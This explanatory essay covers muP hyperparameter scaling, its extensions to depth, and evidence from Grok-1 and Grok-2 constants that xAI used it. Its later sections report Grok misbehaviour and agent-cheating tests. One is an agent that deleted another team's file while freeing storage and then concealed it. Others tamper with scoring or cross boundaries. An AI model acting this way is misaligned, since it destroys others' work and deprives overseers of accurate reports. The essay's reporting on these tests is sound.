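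Kosson and colleagues tested those conditions using models with the design of Meta's LLaMA. muP's rule for Adam depends on the changes in the weights lining up with the inputs, and they found that this holds only briefly at the start of training. An update based on one example lines up perfectly with that example, but an update based on a large batch also includes contributions from all the others, which act like random noise. Their batches held about a million tokens, or pieces of text, while their layers had at most about 6,000 inputs, so the noise outweighed the example's own contribution. After the early phase, a wide network needed updates as large, relative to its weights, as a narrow one did, but muP made the wide network's updates smaller.

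According to Kosson and colleagues, muP still worked because weight decay corrected it. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by a fraction η × λ, where λ is another setting. Over a long run, the shrinking balances the growth from training, and the size of each update relative to the weights settles in proportion to

√(η × λ)

Suppose muP divides the learning rate η by 16 for a wider network. If the weight decay coefficient λ stays the same, the relative updates end up four times smaller. If the engineer multiplies λ by 16, a choice known as independent weight decay, the relative updates end up the same size as before. In the experiments, learning rates transferred well with independent weight decay and poorly without it.

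On this account, muP mainly provides a warm-up, the common practice of starting with small steps and then enlarging them. Kosson and colleagues replaced muP's scaling with a longer, exponential warm-up and still got good transfer, though this sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. They called muP with independent weight decay "a perfectly valid and practical way" to get the same effect.

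Their result is consistent with Hayou's proof, which concerns a different regime, and gives engineers no reason to abandon muP. It is more of a problem for Yang's hope of a robust understanding of scaling, because a recipe that works for a different reason than the theory gives could fail without warning when someone changes the batch size or the optimizer.

### From width to depth

Networks also grow by adding layers, and Yang's attempt to extend muP to depth was less successful. Most deep networks carry information along a main channel, and each block of layers adds a correction to it. In *Tensor Programs VI*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (October 2023) asked how large each correction should be in a network with L blocks. The paper again listed Yang's affiliation as xAI, and Hayou was a co-author.

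The reasoning resembles the argument for width. At the start of training, the corrections are random, so L of them add up to about √L times the size of one, and dividing each by √L keeps the total steady. But the changes that training makes line up across blocks, so each must be even smaller, about 1/L. These rules worked for blocks with a single layer, and the researchers used settings from shallower networks to train networks with thousands of blocks.

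The blocks in transformers, the networks behind most language models, have at least two layers, and there the method failed. In a simple block of two layers with weight matrices A and B, training changes the product to

(B + change in B) × (A + change in A)

Multiplied out, this includes the product of the two changes. Under the √L rule, that term becomes negligible as the network gets deeper, so the two layers stop learning jointly. The researchers saw this in their experiments. With 2 blocks, doubling the learning rate had about the same effect as quadrupling the size of the corrections, but with 1,024 blocks it had the same effect as only doubling them. No fixed rule for adjusting the two settings could turn one pattern into the other, and the researchers concluded that they were missing a crucial setting.

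Yang and his colleagues had rejected dividing the corrections by L instead of √L because neighboring layers would then compute nearly the same thing and waste parameters. Dey, Zhang and colleagues tested division by L in *Don't be lazy* (2025). They also adjusted several other settings for depth, including the learning rates of the normalization layers, and named the result CompleteP. The best learning rate stayed stable from 2 to 128 layers with CompleteP, but not with the √L rule.

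For models with 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed about 12% less computation than muP when each method used its best shape, and 34% less in unusually deep models of 179 layers. The larger figure matters less in practice, since few people would build such a model. In longer training runs with well-chosen batch sizes, the results also depended much less on the learning rate. Several of the researchers worked at Cerebras, a chip company, and ran the experiments on its machines, but they published code that others can check.

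*Tensor Programs VI* had already shown that the two layers in a block can keep learning jointly if the corrections are divided by L. But it mistakenly treated similarity between neighboring layers as a more serious defect than the loss of joint learning. Theory narrowed the choice to a few candidates, and an experiment was needed to identify the right one.

### Whether the theory helps with safety

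Yang hoped that a theory of large networks would guide work on safety. In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues made the fullest recent case for such a theory in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Simon, the lead author, had written the spectral paper with Yang. Simon and his colleagues expect a "learning mechanics" that will predict the broad behavior of networks much as mechanics in physics predicts the behavior of matter, and they cite muP as part of the evidence that it is emerging. They concede that theory still plays little role in everyday practice.

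On safety, they argue that governments will probably need to regulate AI and will struggle to regulate something nobody can describe clearly. A theory could identify the quantities worth measuring. It could also support interpretability, which they compare to biology, with learning mechanics as the underlying physics.

muP itself seems a long way from this. It works out which settings keep the numbers inside a network at a sensible size. The same scaling rules would apply to a network learning to help people and to one learning to deceive them. By making large models cheaper to tune, muP may also speed up the development of the systems that worry safety researchers.

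The closest thing to a safety application in Yang's own papers is a way to debug training. When a model with 6 billion parameters kept failing partway through training, the muTransfer researchers transferred its settings to a model with 100 million parameters, reproduced the failure and fixed it by retuning the small model. It would be very useful to reproduce a large model's dangerous behavior in a small model too. But this failure was easy to see because the training error shot up, and a model can learn the wrong aim while its training goes smoothly.

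The best reply to the skeptics is that muP, though it does little for safety directly, is evidence that deep learning theory can work. Critics have long complained that the field produces elegant results about networks nobody uses. But muP came out of years of abstract mathematics and yielded a prediction that engineers could test and then use to save money. It also gave theorists a reason to stop relying on the older limit, in which networks learn no features and safety researchers have nothing to interpret.

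That is a good argument for continuing the research, but most of Yang's hope remains unfulfilled. Developers could use a theory to judge whether a model is safe only if it explained which features the model learns from its data and how the model will behave in new situations. muP and Tensor Programs do not yet do this for any model in commercial use.

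## What the Grok models show about the mathematics and the mission

The main evidence that Yang's mathematics went into Grok is his own account. In the abstract for his Fields Institute talk of 13 November 2023, he wrote that hyperparameter transfer had become a "critical component" of frontier AI systems, "including xAI's Grok", and that Tensor Programs made it possible. He was almost certainly referring to Grok-1, which xAI had finished pretraining the month before, according to the company's *Open Release of Grok-1*.

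Yang was in a position to know whether the component was critical or merely useful, but he was also advertising a talk on his own theory, and nobody outside xAI could test his claim. The company later published the weights of two Grok models, along with the settings needed to run them, and a few of those settings are relevant to the claim.

### The scaling constants in Grok-1 and Grok-2

xAI released Grok-1 on 17 March 2024 as 770 files totaling 296 gigabytes, according to the University of Kentucky's *Grok-1 Weights Released*. The model has 314 billion parameters in 64 layers and a width of 6,144, as listed in the code repository, xAI's *Grok-1*. It is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains eight alternative sub-networks, and a small component called a router picks two of them for each token, so only about a quarter of the weights are active at a time. The release was the raw model, before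 any training to hold a conversation.

Grok-2, whose weights xAI published in August 2025, is wider than Grok-1. A copy of its settings on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, gives a width of 8,192. The model again has 64 layers, and its router again picks two of eight experts.

Both models use multipliers, which are fixed numbers that scale a layer's entire output. The embedding multiplier scales the list of numbers that the model looks up for each token. The output multiplier scales the model's scores for each possible next token. A GitHub script, *Convert grok-1 weight to torch*, which loads Grok-1 through xAI's own code, lists Grok-1's multipliers to sixteen digits. The same values appear in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and in a version of Grok-1 adapted for Hugging Face.

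| | Grok-1 | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 6,144 | 8,192 |
| Embedding multiplier | 78.3837 | 90.5097 |
| √width | 78.3837 | 90.5097 |
| Output multiplier | 0.57735 | 0.5 |
| √(2,048 / width) | 0.57735 | 0.5 |

xAI has not explained these numbers, so the match with the two formulas is an inference from the arithmetic. The embedding multiplier proves little. The original transformer of 2017 also multiplied its embeddings by the square root of the width, and many models have copied it.

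The output multiplier, 0.5773502691896257, looks like the result of a formula, since someone choosing it by hand would probably have settled on 0.6 or 0.58. It shrinks as the model gets wider, as muP requires, and would be exactly 1 at a width of 2,048. The two models have the same number of layers and experts, so neither can explain the change in the multiplier.

At first sight the square root looks wrong. muP is often written with an output multiplier that shrinks in proportion to the width itself, which would give 1/3 for Grok-1 and 1/4 for Grok-2. But the right multiplier depends on the size of the weights it multiplies. Grok-1 uses a single table of weights both to look up tokens on the way in and to score them on the way out. Suppose the entries of that table start with a typical size of 1/√n, where n is the width. The multipliers then turn them into

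on the way in: √n × 1/√n = 1

on the way out: √(2,048/n) × 1/√n = √2,048 / n

The first does not depend on width, and the second shrinks as 1/n. muP requires exactly this of the first and last layers.

The multipliers also let the first and last layers meet muP's requirements with a single learning rate, η, which they share because they use the same table. As the width n grows, muP requires steps in the first layer to stay the same size and steps in the last to shrink as 1/n. After the multipliers, the step size is √n × η in the first layer and √(2,048/n) × η in the last, so both requirements hold if η shrinks as 1/√n. If the output multiplier were 2,048/n and the embedding multiplier stayed the same, no single learning rate rule would satisfy both. The square root is therefore the version of muP that suits a shared table with this embedding multiplier.

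This makes it very likely that xAI used muP, or something close to it, for both models. It is not proof, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through any two points, and the evidence is only that these two numbers come out so neatly. The starting size of 1/√n is also an assumption, because the published weights are from the end of training. The setup script for Grok-1 lists an initial scale of 1.0 for the embeddings, which is compatible with the assumption but does not confirm it. The Grok-2 settings do not show whether that model shares its embedding table.

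Another constant in Grok-1 doesn't show whether xAI used muP. The model multiplies its attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others, by 0.0884, or 1/√128. This is the usual rule for attention heads of size 128, which divides by the square root of the head size. muP divides by the head size instead, but the two rules differ only by a fixed factor if the head size stays the same. It did stay the same in Grok-2, which xAI made wider by using 64 heads of size 128 instead of 48.

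xAI may not have tuned its settings at a width of 2,048. In muP, that would be the reference width, at which the multipliers have no effect, and an engineer can tune a narrower model. A version of Grok-1 with a third of the width and everything else in proportion would have about a ninth of the parameters. That is 35 billion, which is large for a model that has to be trained hundreds of times.

Most of muP would not be visible in a released model. Anyone running Grok needs the multipliers, because the scores come out wrong without them, but not the learning rates. The release omits the learning rates and the weight decay, which Kosson and colleagues found could matter more than muP's own scaling over a long training run. xAI has also published no tuning runs and no comparison with a Grok trained another way. xAI probably used muP, but we can't tell how much money it saved or how much better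 it made the model.

xAI did not rely on scaling rules alone to keep the numbers in a sensible range. Grok-2 also puts a soft limit on several of its scores using the formula

limited score = limit × tanh(score / limit)

The limit is 30 for attention and the router, and 50 for the final output. A limit of 30 barely changes an attention score of 10, which becomes 9.6, but it reduces a score of 100 to 29.9. This is an ordinary engineering safeguard, and a complete theory of how large networks behave might make it unnecessary.

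### What else Yang did at xAI

Neither set of files contains a record of who did what. Yang is the obvious person to have brought muP to Grok, but Babuschkin had also worked on the method, and by late 2023 it had been published, so any engineer could have used it.

Press accounts of xAI's organization add little about Yang's role. Fortune (2023) listed him that November only as "Mathematician at xAI". When Fortune (2026) looked back at the founders who had left, it linked Wu to the reasoning team and Kosic to infrastructure, but for Yang it mentioned only his former employer. His papers from these years continue the theory he worked on before xAI and do not describe how the company trained its models.

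Musk also wanted Grok to take over much of X's engineering, including the system that recommends posts. Wayt's *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk's Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok* reports that he put two other xAI engineers, twin brothers, in charge of that change. X has published part of the code, but *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, noted that Grok's role in choosing posts remained unclear. Yang's part in the project, if he had one, is unknown.

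The case for Yang's influence is weaker still for the later Grok models. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reports Musk's statement that pretraining Grok 3 took ten times as much computing power as Grok 2, and links the run to a cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia chips. In the best published experiment with muP, a model tuned that way roughly matched one twice its size, which is a valuable gain but much smaller than a tenfold increase in computing power. If xAI used muP for both models, muP cannot explain why Grok 3 was better than Grok 2.

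Some of Grok's ability also came from OpenAI's models. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models* reports on Musk's 2026 testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he defined distillation as using one AI model to train another. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI had done this with OpenAI, Musk replied that AI companies generally do it. The lawyer took that as a yes, and Musk said "Partly". He added that it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own.

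Musk did not say which Grok models he meant or how much of their training was involved. His answer is compatible with xAI's description of Grok-1 as "trained from scratch", since a company can start from random weights and still train on text that another model wrote. But the admission fits awkwardly with the mission, because the founders had wanted to get beyond imitating human writing and its errors, and a model trained on another chatbot's output also inherits that chatbot's errors.

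### The Riemann hypothesis and Grok's own mathematics

For Musk, an AI had to solve at least one fundamental question to count as AGI. In the launch transcript on Readwise, he gives an example: "Where's that Riemann hypothesis solution? I don't see it." The hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed.

The solution came on 20 November 2026 from another company, Anthropic, where the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end (Golden, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs and confirmed it the next day (Williams,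 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September.

Others besides Musk had picked this problem. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Yudkowsky called a proof the result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He added that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

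This is a mixed result for xAI's founders. Szegedy and Wu argued in 2023 that AI should learn to reason through mathematics that a computer can check, and the Riemann proof suggests they were right about where such work could lead. But both had left xAI by the time a competitor produced the proof. The proof is also longer than all the machine-checkable mathematics that existed in 2023, according to an estimate of that total by the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich at the time.

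Kontorovich told Golden that a computer is far pickier than he is, so he expected the proof to satisfy him too. He added, "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet." Yang had written that xAI's AI would let everyone understand the mathematical universe. A correct proof that experts still have to work through doesn't quite fulfill that hope, whichever company's model produced it.

Grok has contributed some mathematics of its own. One of the clearest examples came in January 2026, the month Yang left. Paata Ivanisvili, a mathematician at the University of California, Irvine, wrote on X that a test version of Grok 4.20 had improved a result he had been working on with a student. They wanted to know how small a certain measure of random fluctuation can be for a set that takes up a fraction p of an interval. For small p, they had proved a lower bound that behaves like

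p × √log(1/p)

Within about five minutes, Grok produced a formula that raised this to

p × log(1/p)

If p is one in a million, the new bound is higher by a factor of about 3.7, ignoring constants. The formula is the average square root of the time a randomly jittering particle, starting at p, takes to leave the interval from 0 to 1. A particle that starts very close to 0 usually leaves almost at once, but occasionally it wanders far into the interval first, and these rare long trips produce the extra logarithm.

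Ivanisvili described this as a small step in understanding such fluctuations. The result was new mathematics that an expert found useful, which most AI systems could not have produced when xAI began. But it answered a specialized question that a human had already set up, and it is much smaller in scale than the Riemann proof.

xAI's larger claims for Grok rest on test scores. It introduced Grok 4 in July 2025 as the world's smartest AI, pointing to a score of 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. That was nearly double the next best model's score. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) likewise claimed record results on academic and industry tests. Such scores showed that xAI could compete with older companies within two years of its founding. But somebody already knows the answer to every question on a test like that, so a high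 score does not add to anyone's understanding of the universe.

### Grok and the truth

Musk also hoped that a truth-seeking AI would be safe. On 8 July 2025, the day before xAI introduced Grok 4, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI apologized four days later and blamed a change to the code that fed instructions to the bot, which it said was separate from the underlying language model. For 16 hours, old instructions had told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending the politically correct, and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. According to xAI, this led the bot to echo extremist posts by users.

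If that explanation is right, the failure had nothing to do with how xAI scaled its networks, and muP could not have prevented it. But the failure does count against Musk's case for truth as a stable aim. He had worried that a small change could flip an AI's moral rules into their opposite, though Alexander doubted this. Here, a few lines of instructions were enough to make a supposedly truth-seeking chatbot praise Hitler. The change was to the chatbot's instructions rather than its training, so this was not quite the reversal Musk had feared, but a firm commitment to the truth should have survived it.

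A quieter failure the same month was more revealing, because Grok 4, without being told to, looked up its owner's opinion, which is a poor way to find out what is true. In *14 posts tagged “grok”*, on his blog, the programmer Simon Willison recorded asking it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Before answering, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison found no instruction telling it to do so and guessed that the model had connected its own identity with xAI and its owner. xAI later gave a similar explanation and changed the instructions.

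xAI was also slow to publish its safety tests. Nolan (2025) reported a week after the launch that Grok 4 had come out without a system card, the report on risks and safeguards that leading developers usually publish with a new model. xAI said that it had run tests internally but gave no details. Its card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. By the time of xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, the company was reporting on misuse, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

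According to The Decoder, xAI let users make fake nude images of real people for weeks around the turn of 2026 and backed down only under pressure from the authorities. Yang worked at xAI when this began and throughout the events of July and August 2025. No public evidence connects him with the bot's instructions, the timing of the safety report or the image tool.

The most recent evidence dates from December 2026, after his exit, when the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 0.8%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and only Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse, at 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*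 (2026).

Cheating here means tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent asked to free up storage space that deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. This is close to the problem Alexander raised about training, that a model rewarded for passing tests may have learned only to make the work look done.

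Grok 4.7 does better on a test of factual knowledge. *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026) reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, the model answered 47% of the questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 29%. This rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly when it could have declined to answer. Out of every 100 questions, Grok 4.7 got 47 right and about 15 wrong, and it mostly declined to answer the other 38.
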